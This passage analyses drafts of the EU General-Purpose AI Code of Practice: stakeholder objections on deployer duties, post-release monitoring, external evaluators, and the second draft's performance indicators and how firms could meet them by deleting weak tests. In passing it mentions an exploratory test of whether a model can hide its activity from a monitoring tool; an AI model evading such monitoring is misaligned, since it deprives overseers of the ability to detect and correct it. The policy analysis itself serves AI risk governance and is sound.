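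The ACM committee argued that such provisions put duties on deployers in a code for model providers. It asked the Chairs either to remove them or to widen the Code openly and give deployers proper representation in the working groups. Either would be fairer than imposing the duties through contracts. A provider could also test a few typical products itself, so that hundreds of licensees with less expertise wouldn't have to repeat similar work.

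### Monitoring and outside evaluators

Microsoft wanted monitoring after release to consist of receiving, investigating and acting on reports from the companies that build or deploy systems. It cited privacy and possible conflicts with the requirements of highly regulated customers. The Chairs had already met part of this concern by encouraging rather than requiring providers to log usage, and only where providers run a closed model themselves and protect users' privacy. They said they did not want to prescribe a single technique. The duty to obtain evidence through licences could still cause difficulties for a bank or a hospital. But relying on reports would miss a lot of misuse, since attackers don't report themselves and the company whose product they use may not notice them.

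The paper also objected to giving external evaluators time, engineering support, computing budgets and "non-restrictive" access on request. Under the second draft, access after release must be both "secure" and "non-restrictive", and evaluators must follow rules of engagement. The two adjectives are hard to reconcile, so Microsoft had good reason to want clearer wording. As alternatives, it proposed external research, responsible disclosure (telling the provider about a flaw before publishing it) and bug bounties (payments for finding flaws). The Chairs had already included versions of these, and also wanted a safe harbour so that researchers who tested a model in good faith would not face legal or financial consequences.

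Outside testing before release was more contentious. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, wanted the Code to require testing by qualified and independent third parties (Lobbyregister, *Änderungen des Verhaltenskodex für KI-Modelle*, 2025). Providers had told the Chairs that external evaluation was still a young field and that a strict rule could turn into pre-approval of new models.

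Under the Chairs' compromise, a provider needs outside assessors for a risk if it cannot show that its model adds no risk beyond models already on the EU market, or if it lacks the expertise to assess the risk itself. If it searches in good faith and finds nobody suitable, it can rely on its own tests and explain why. It can also reject the assessors' conclusions if it records the disagreement. These exceptions make sense when evaluators are scarce, but they let the provider judge first whether its own evidence is good enough. The AI Office may learn the provider's reasons only when the model reaches the market, because the Model Report is not due before then.

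### Firm duties and encouragement

CAIDP's complaint about the phrase "are encouraged" applies only partly to these steps, because Signatories commit to identifying, analysing and evaluating risks and to collecting evidence. Making some of the encouragements mandatory would also be a mistake. For example, the Chairs encouraged Signatories to use their knowledge of similar models to reduce testing, and a duty to do so would oblige them to test less. CAIDP's complaint is stronger on participation, since providers are encouraged but not required to include civil society when they identify risks. Many of the firm commitments also contain phrases such as "where appropriate", which a count of encouragements does not capture.

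CAIDP also wanted providers to publish their risk assessments. Commitment 21 requires providers to publish their Framework and their Model Reports "or similar documents", with sensitive details removed. The Chairs had relaxed this provision after providers called it overly burdensome, so a provider can now publish a model card or system card, the kind of summary that often accompanies a new model. Such a summary may report that a model stayed below the unacceptable cyber tier without including enough detail for other researchers to check the result.

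### What remained, and the work on forecasting

The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) kept the Code's objectives but refined its measures. It cut the number of commitments on systemic risk from 19 to 16, which the European Commission presented as part of a more streamlined structure.

The final Code's safety and security chapter keeps the basic procedure but moves evidence collection into the analysis step, where providers need it. Analysis consists of gathering general information, evaluating the model, modelling the risk, estimating it and monitoring the model after release. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, providers then decide whether the risk is acceptable, using risk tiers with built-in safety margins. The chapter defines the tiers mainly by capability, but it requires providers to consider probability and severity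 when estimating a risk, which gave the ACM committee part of what it wanted. It also keeps internal validity, external validity and reproducibility as standards, but drops portability.

The German industry association Bitkom found the final Code simpler than the early drafts and closer to the law. In *EU stellt hohe Anforderungen an KI-Anbieter* (2025), it still warned of difficult risk assessments and heavy bureaucracy.

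Signatories now meet with the AI Office in a Signatory Taskforce to discuss how to carry out these steps. According to *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation*, from the digital-policy project CADE, the Taskforce's third meeting, in March 2026, covered forecasting, including how companies should estimate when their models might reach higher levels of capability. The second draft's Measure 4.4 had asked for the same kind of estimate. A forecast gives a company time to prepare safeguards, but only if it specifies the tier and the early signs precisely enough for someone to tell if it was wrong.

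CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency* reports that at the fourth meeting, on 17 July 2026, the AI Office discussed how data on real-world use could complement tests before release. This is a broader view of monitoring than Microsoft had proposed. The meeting also covered "marginal-risk" clauses, which let a provider consider changing its safety approach when competitors deploy increasingly capable but potentially unsafe models. Such clauses weaken the case for setting tiers in advance, because a company that relaxes its limits can give others a reason to do the same. The AI Office told signatories to use these clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards.

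## The performance indicators and their targets

In the second draft, the Chairs tried to set numerical targets for how much testing was enough through key performance indicators (KPIs), since a provider can carry out every step of a risk assessment and still test too little. Under Measure 10.2, for example, providers commit to running state-of-the-art evaluations, and a KPI adds that 80% of the evaluations for the highest risk tier should meet that standard. The Chairs dropped all the KPIs in the third draft, less than three months later.

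### Why the Chairs added KPIs

Article 56 of the AI Act calls for codes of practice to include key performance indicators (KPIs) "as appropriate", and the Chairs used them to make the Measures more specific. The second draft's drafting principles also describe a larger role for KPIs. A Measure on a severe risk might have several, so that a provider would have to act on the risk or show that it was extremely unlikely. KPIs might also be used in "if-then" rules, under which a model with a certain capability would need certain safeguards, and further KPIs would track those safeguards.

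The draft contains only the beginnings of a set of key performance indicators (KPIs) and targets. The Chairs labelled each KPI "potential", and the set shows signs of haste. A KPI on protecting model weights appears twice, under two Measures, and one on explaining departures from scientific rigour has no target.

Commitments 7 to 9, on identifying, analysing and evaluating risks, have no KPIs. The Chairs wrote that missing KPIs reflected a lack of time rather than a final decision. Two KPIs elsewhere partly fill the gap. Providers should define an unacceptable tier for every risk they identify, and the Model Report should compare every risk with and without safeguards. But these KPIs measure only whether the provider completed those steps. It is much harder to devise a KPI that would show whether a provider had missed a risk or set a tier too high.

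Not every Measure in the second draft has KPIs. Even Commitment 10 has none for safety margins or for testing a model inside larger systems. Laura Caroli therefore overstates their coverage in CSIS's *Talks on the EU AI Act Code of Practice*, published before the third draft, when she says every Measure has them.

### The 18 indicators

Commitments 6 and 10, on when to assess risk and how to collect evidence, together contain 18 key performance indicators (KPIs). Several have lower targets for small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs). The table combines KPIs that set different targets for the same thing.

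| Group | What the provider counts | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluations | Re-run every six months | 100% for the highest tier, 50% for lower tiers |
| | State-of-the-art | 80% for the highest tier, 50% for lower tiers |
| | High internal and external validity | 75% |
| | Reproduced | 50% for the highest tier |
| | Fully portable | 25% (SMEs: 0%) |
| | Uncertainty reported | 100% |
| | Useful for forecasting | 10% |
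| Staff hours | Elicitation, compared with the largest non-safety project | 75% for the highest tier, 33% for lower tiers |
| | Exploratory safety research, as a share of all research hours | 10% (SMEs and providers that release only open-source models: 0%) |
| Sharing | Organisations that receive guidance on best practice | 10 (SMEs: 0) |
| | New evaluation tools shared with at least five others | 3 (SMEs and providers that "substantially" release open-source models: 0) |
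| Monitoring and other evidence | Kinds of evidence that do not require the model, such as incident records | 2 on average for the highest tier |
| | Risks monitored after release | 75% in the highest tier, in at least three ways; 50% in lower tiers, in at least one way |
| | Licensees that report actionable evidence | 50% for the highest tier |

A firm with a target of zero still has the underlying duty. An SME, for example, commits to exploratory work that suits its size, but it has no quota to meet. The Chairs said they wanted to reduce bureaucracy for small firms, which is a good reason for these exceptions.

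The exceptions for open-source providers are harder to defend. Exploratory research looks for dangers that nobody has thought to test for, and a provider that has published its model's weights cannot recall them if someone later finds such a danger. Outside researchers may do some of this work, but mostly after release. The exceptions also differ in scope. A company that publishes most of its models but keeps its best one closed might not have to share tools, depending on what "substantially" means, though it would still have to meet the target for exploratory research.

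### How to meet a target by deleting tests

If a company's Model Report lists 20 evaluations for the highest cyber tier, the targets require 16 of them to be state-of-the-art and 10 to have been reproduced.

Only 14 of the company's 20 evaluations, or 70%, are state-of-the-art. It could replace two weak evaluations with better ones and reach 16 of 20, or add ten good ones and reach 24 of 30. But the easiest way to meet the target is to delete three weak ones, which leaves 14 of 17, or 82%, with no new evidence. The deletion can also fix a shortfall in reproduced evaluations. If the company had reproduced nine of the original 20, but none of the three it deleted, the reproduced share would rise from 45% to 53%.

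Deleting a weak test can be sensible, and the draft directs providers to retire tests that no longer work. But one of the three might be a rough first test of whether the model can hide its activity from a monitoring tool. Measure 10.3 allows exploratory tests to be less rigorous, yet including one lowers the company's score. Leaving out the result would improve the KPI but might breach Measure 5.2, which requires the Model Report to contain the results of the risk assessment. A company that never ran the test would avoid the lower score without omitting any result.

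A company could raise the share of its evaluations that pass by deleting those that don't, because it controls the total as well as the number that pass. This conflicts with the Chairs' principle that KPIs should be robust against circumvention and avoid unnecessary proxies. The Chairs expected some circumvention, since they added that the AI Office would monitor KPIs that were open to it. Requiring a minimum number of good evaluations for each risk would have prevented the deletions from helping, although a company could then split one test into three to reach the minimum.

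Some of the figures also depend on the company's own judgement. One KPI counts evaluations that "are considered state-of-the-art" without specifying who decides. The KPI on reproduction doesn't specify who must repeat the test, so a second team at the same company might be enough.

The target is for half of licensees to report actionable evidence about risks in the highest tier, so a provider could miss it because its licensees have seen no sign of those risks. A firm that uses the model to answer questions about parcel deliveries, for example, will probably never see any sign of a major cyberattack.

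### Counting engineering hours

KPI 10.4.1 concerns elicitation, the work of getting a model to show everything it can do in a test. For the highest tier, it sets a target of 75% for engineering hours spent on elicitation "as compared to the largest internal non-safety project". Suppose a company's largest such project took 40,000 engineering hours, including 4,000 on elicitation to get the best performance out of a coding product. If the target is measured against the whole project, the company must spend 30,000 hours, about a year's work for 18 engineers. If it is measured against only the project's elicitation hours, the company must spend 3,000 hours, less than a year's work for two.

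Measure 10.4 supports the lower figure because it commits providers to roughly matching the "elicitation efforts" of their leading non-safety research projects. The KPI is also ambiguous because it refers to an "average percentage" for evaluations. If the company had to spend an average of 3,000 hours on each of its 20 evaluations, the total would be 60,000 hours, more than the entire commercial project took. The Chairs are very unlikely to have meant this, but a company's lawyers would have wanted to confirm that before it signed.

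Caroli thought a responsible company should find the commitment to match elicitation efforts obvious. In support, Caroli quoted OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who had written that progress on safety and capabilities often has to go together. This is a good argument for the Measure, but it does not show that effort should be measured in hours.

Microsoft's paper, *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft*, warns that fixed percentages of engineering hours could lock in current approaches to risk assessment and give companies less reason to develop new techniques and automated tools, for example for red teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses). If a new tool let a company do 3,000 hours of elicitation in 600, and do it better, its score would fall from 75% to 15%.

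The objection is a little weaker than it looks because the KPI is a ratio, so the score stays the same if the same tool also speeds up elicitation in the commercial project. But a company that automated its safety tests first would score worse than one that automated them last, and the Code should encourage companies to automate them first. Hours are easier to defend as a measure of exploratory research, because nobody can know in advance what such research will find, and the time spent on it is one of the few things a regulator can count.

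### What the industry wanted

CCIA Europe, a trade association for technology companies, responded on the day the draft came out. Its statement, *EU's GPAI Code* (2024), complained that the draft revived ideas lawmakers had rejected, including mandatory third-party assessment and different treatment for smaller and larger developers. It warned that developers' adherence to the Code was "seriously at risk". The statement does not mention KPIs, but the lower targets for SMEs are a clear case of different treatment. Article 56 of the AI Act supports the Chairs on this point, since it requires KPIs to reflect differences in participants' size and capacity.

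Google's German subsidiary sent papers on the Code to two ministries in Berlin in February 2025, according to Lobbyregister's *Erarbeitung von Sicherheitsstandards für KI-Modelle und Sicherstellung von internationaler Harmonisierung* (2025). On 17 February, the subsidiary sent the finance ministry a two-page *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*. The summary says the KPIs "set perverse incentives" and would distract from real model safety, but it does not identify which ones. It recommends tying the KPIs to the objectives of safety and transparency without prescribing how to reach those objectives.

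A longer and more specific paper, *Position Paper on v2 of the draft GPAI Code*, presents the shared views of several model providers and went to the ministry for digital affairs on 25 February. The providers objected to re-running evaluations every six months and wanted to repeat them only after material changes. They also wanted to remove the duty to share tools, along with its KPIs, because of concerns about intellectual property and competition.

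The providers' objection to the six-month rule was reasonable, but their alternative would miss some increases in risk. Attackers may find better prompts and tools for a model even if it does not change, so an old test result can understate the risk. Retesting is useful if the company updates its techniques first. The KPI does not measure whether it has done so, and a company that repeated exactly the same test on the same model would still score 100%.

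In the joint paper, the providers also asked the Chairs to take discrimination off the compulsory list of systemic risks, arguing that it was not specific to high-impact capabilities and depended heavily on how companies deployed a model. According to the paper, the Chairs had raised this possibility themselves in an open question in their January feedback form. The change appeared in the third draft two weeks later. The providers had marked the paper "confidential", but it became public through the Bundestag's lobby register.

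### Methods or outcomes

Microsoft and Google both wanted KPIs that measured outcomes instead of methods. These are hard to define for systemic risks. The most important outcome is that nobody uses the model in a major attack, but such attacks are rare, so a year without one is weak evidence that a company's tests are good.

Comparing the company's results with an outside team's would be more practical. If the company's own team got a model through four stages of a simulated break-in and an outside team got it through seven, the company's elicitation was poor, however many hours it spent. A KPI based on this gap would reward automation and leave the choice of method to the company, but it would need outside evaluators with good access to the model. The joint paper calls the draft's provisions on deeper access to a model's internals a "red line" and would limit outsiders to an API, the interface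 through which software sends requests to a model. The providers had real security concerns, but tighter limits on outside testing make outcomes harder to measure.

One argument for countable targets is that the alternatives are vague. Without a number, a company can call its testing "appropriate" and the AI Office has to argue about what that means. With a number, the AI Office can compare companies with each other and over time, and a safety team can cite it when asking for more staff. The ACM Europe Technology Policy Committee favoured regularly checked metrics and proposed extending the KPIs with a register of known violations, such as breaches of copyright or security. CAIDP called more generally for firm requirements instead of encouragements.

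Some of the 18 KPIs would probably have worked well. For example, the requirement to report uncertainty for every evaluation is easy to check, hard for companies to meet by deleting tests, and leaves them free to choose which tests to run. The Chairs could have kept KPIs like this and dropped those based on hours. They could also have kept the numbers as guidance. Caroli suggested something similar for the draft's deadlines, saying they should help companies adapt to a common timetable without exposing them to fines.

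### Why the KPIs disappeared

The Chairs received 336 submissions on the second draft, according to the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues, 2025). In the third draft, they removed every KPI and told stakeholders not to expect any in the final Code. They explained only that they had "sharpened the reporting Commitments" instead, and did not say which objections had persuaded them.

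LexisNexis's *EU AI Act* (2025) describes the third draft as a shift from prescriptive rules to results-focused expectations, which is close to what Microsoft and Google had requested. But the Chairs went further than the industry papers, which had proposed better KPIs or the removal of particular ones. The Chairs may have wanted to make the Code easier to sign, since a voluntary code achieves little if the main companies stay out of it. The law firm Slaughter and May noted that several large providers had said they would not sign the previous version.

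The Chairs' principles also gave them a reason to drop the KPIs. The third draft kept the rule against circumvention and unnecessary proxies, and several of the KPIs would have broken it. The Chairs still expected only a small number of providers to be covered. With so few companies, the AI Office can read each report in full and has less need for a score.

The final Code has no KPIs either. Providers instead have to describe their evaluations in the Model Report and justify their conclusion that the risk is acceptable. The company with 20 evaluations therefore gains nothing by deleting three rough tests, and it may want to keep them if they support its reasoning. But it no longer has to report that only 14 of the 20 were state-of-the-art, so the AI Office would have to work that out from the descriptions.
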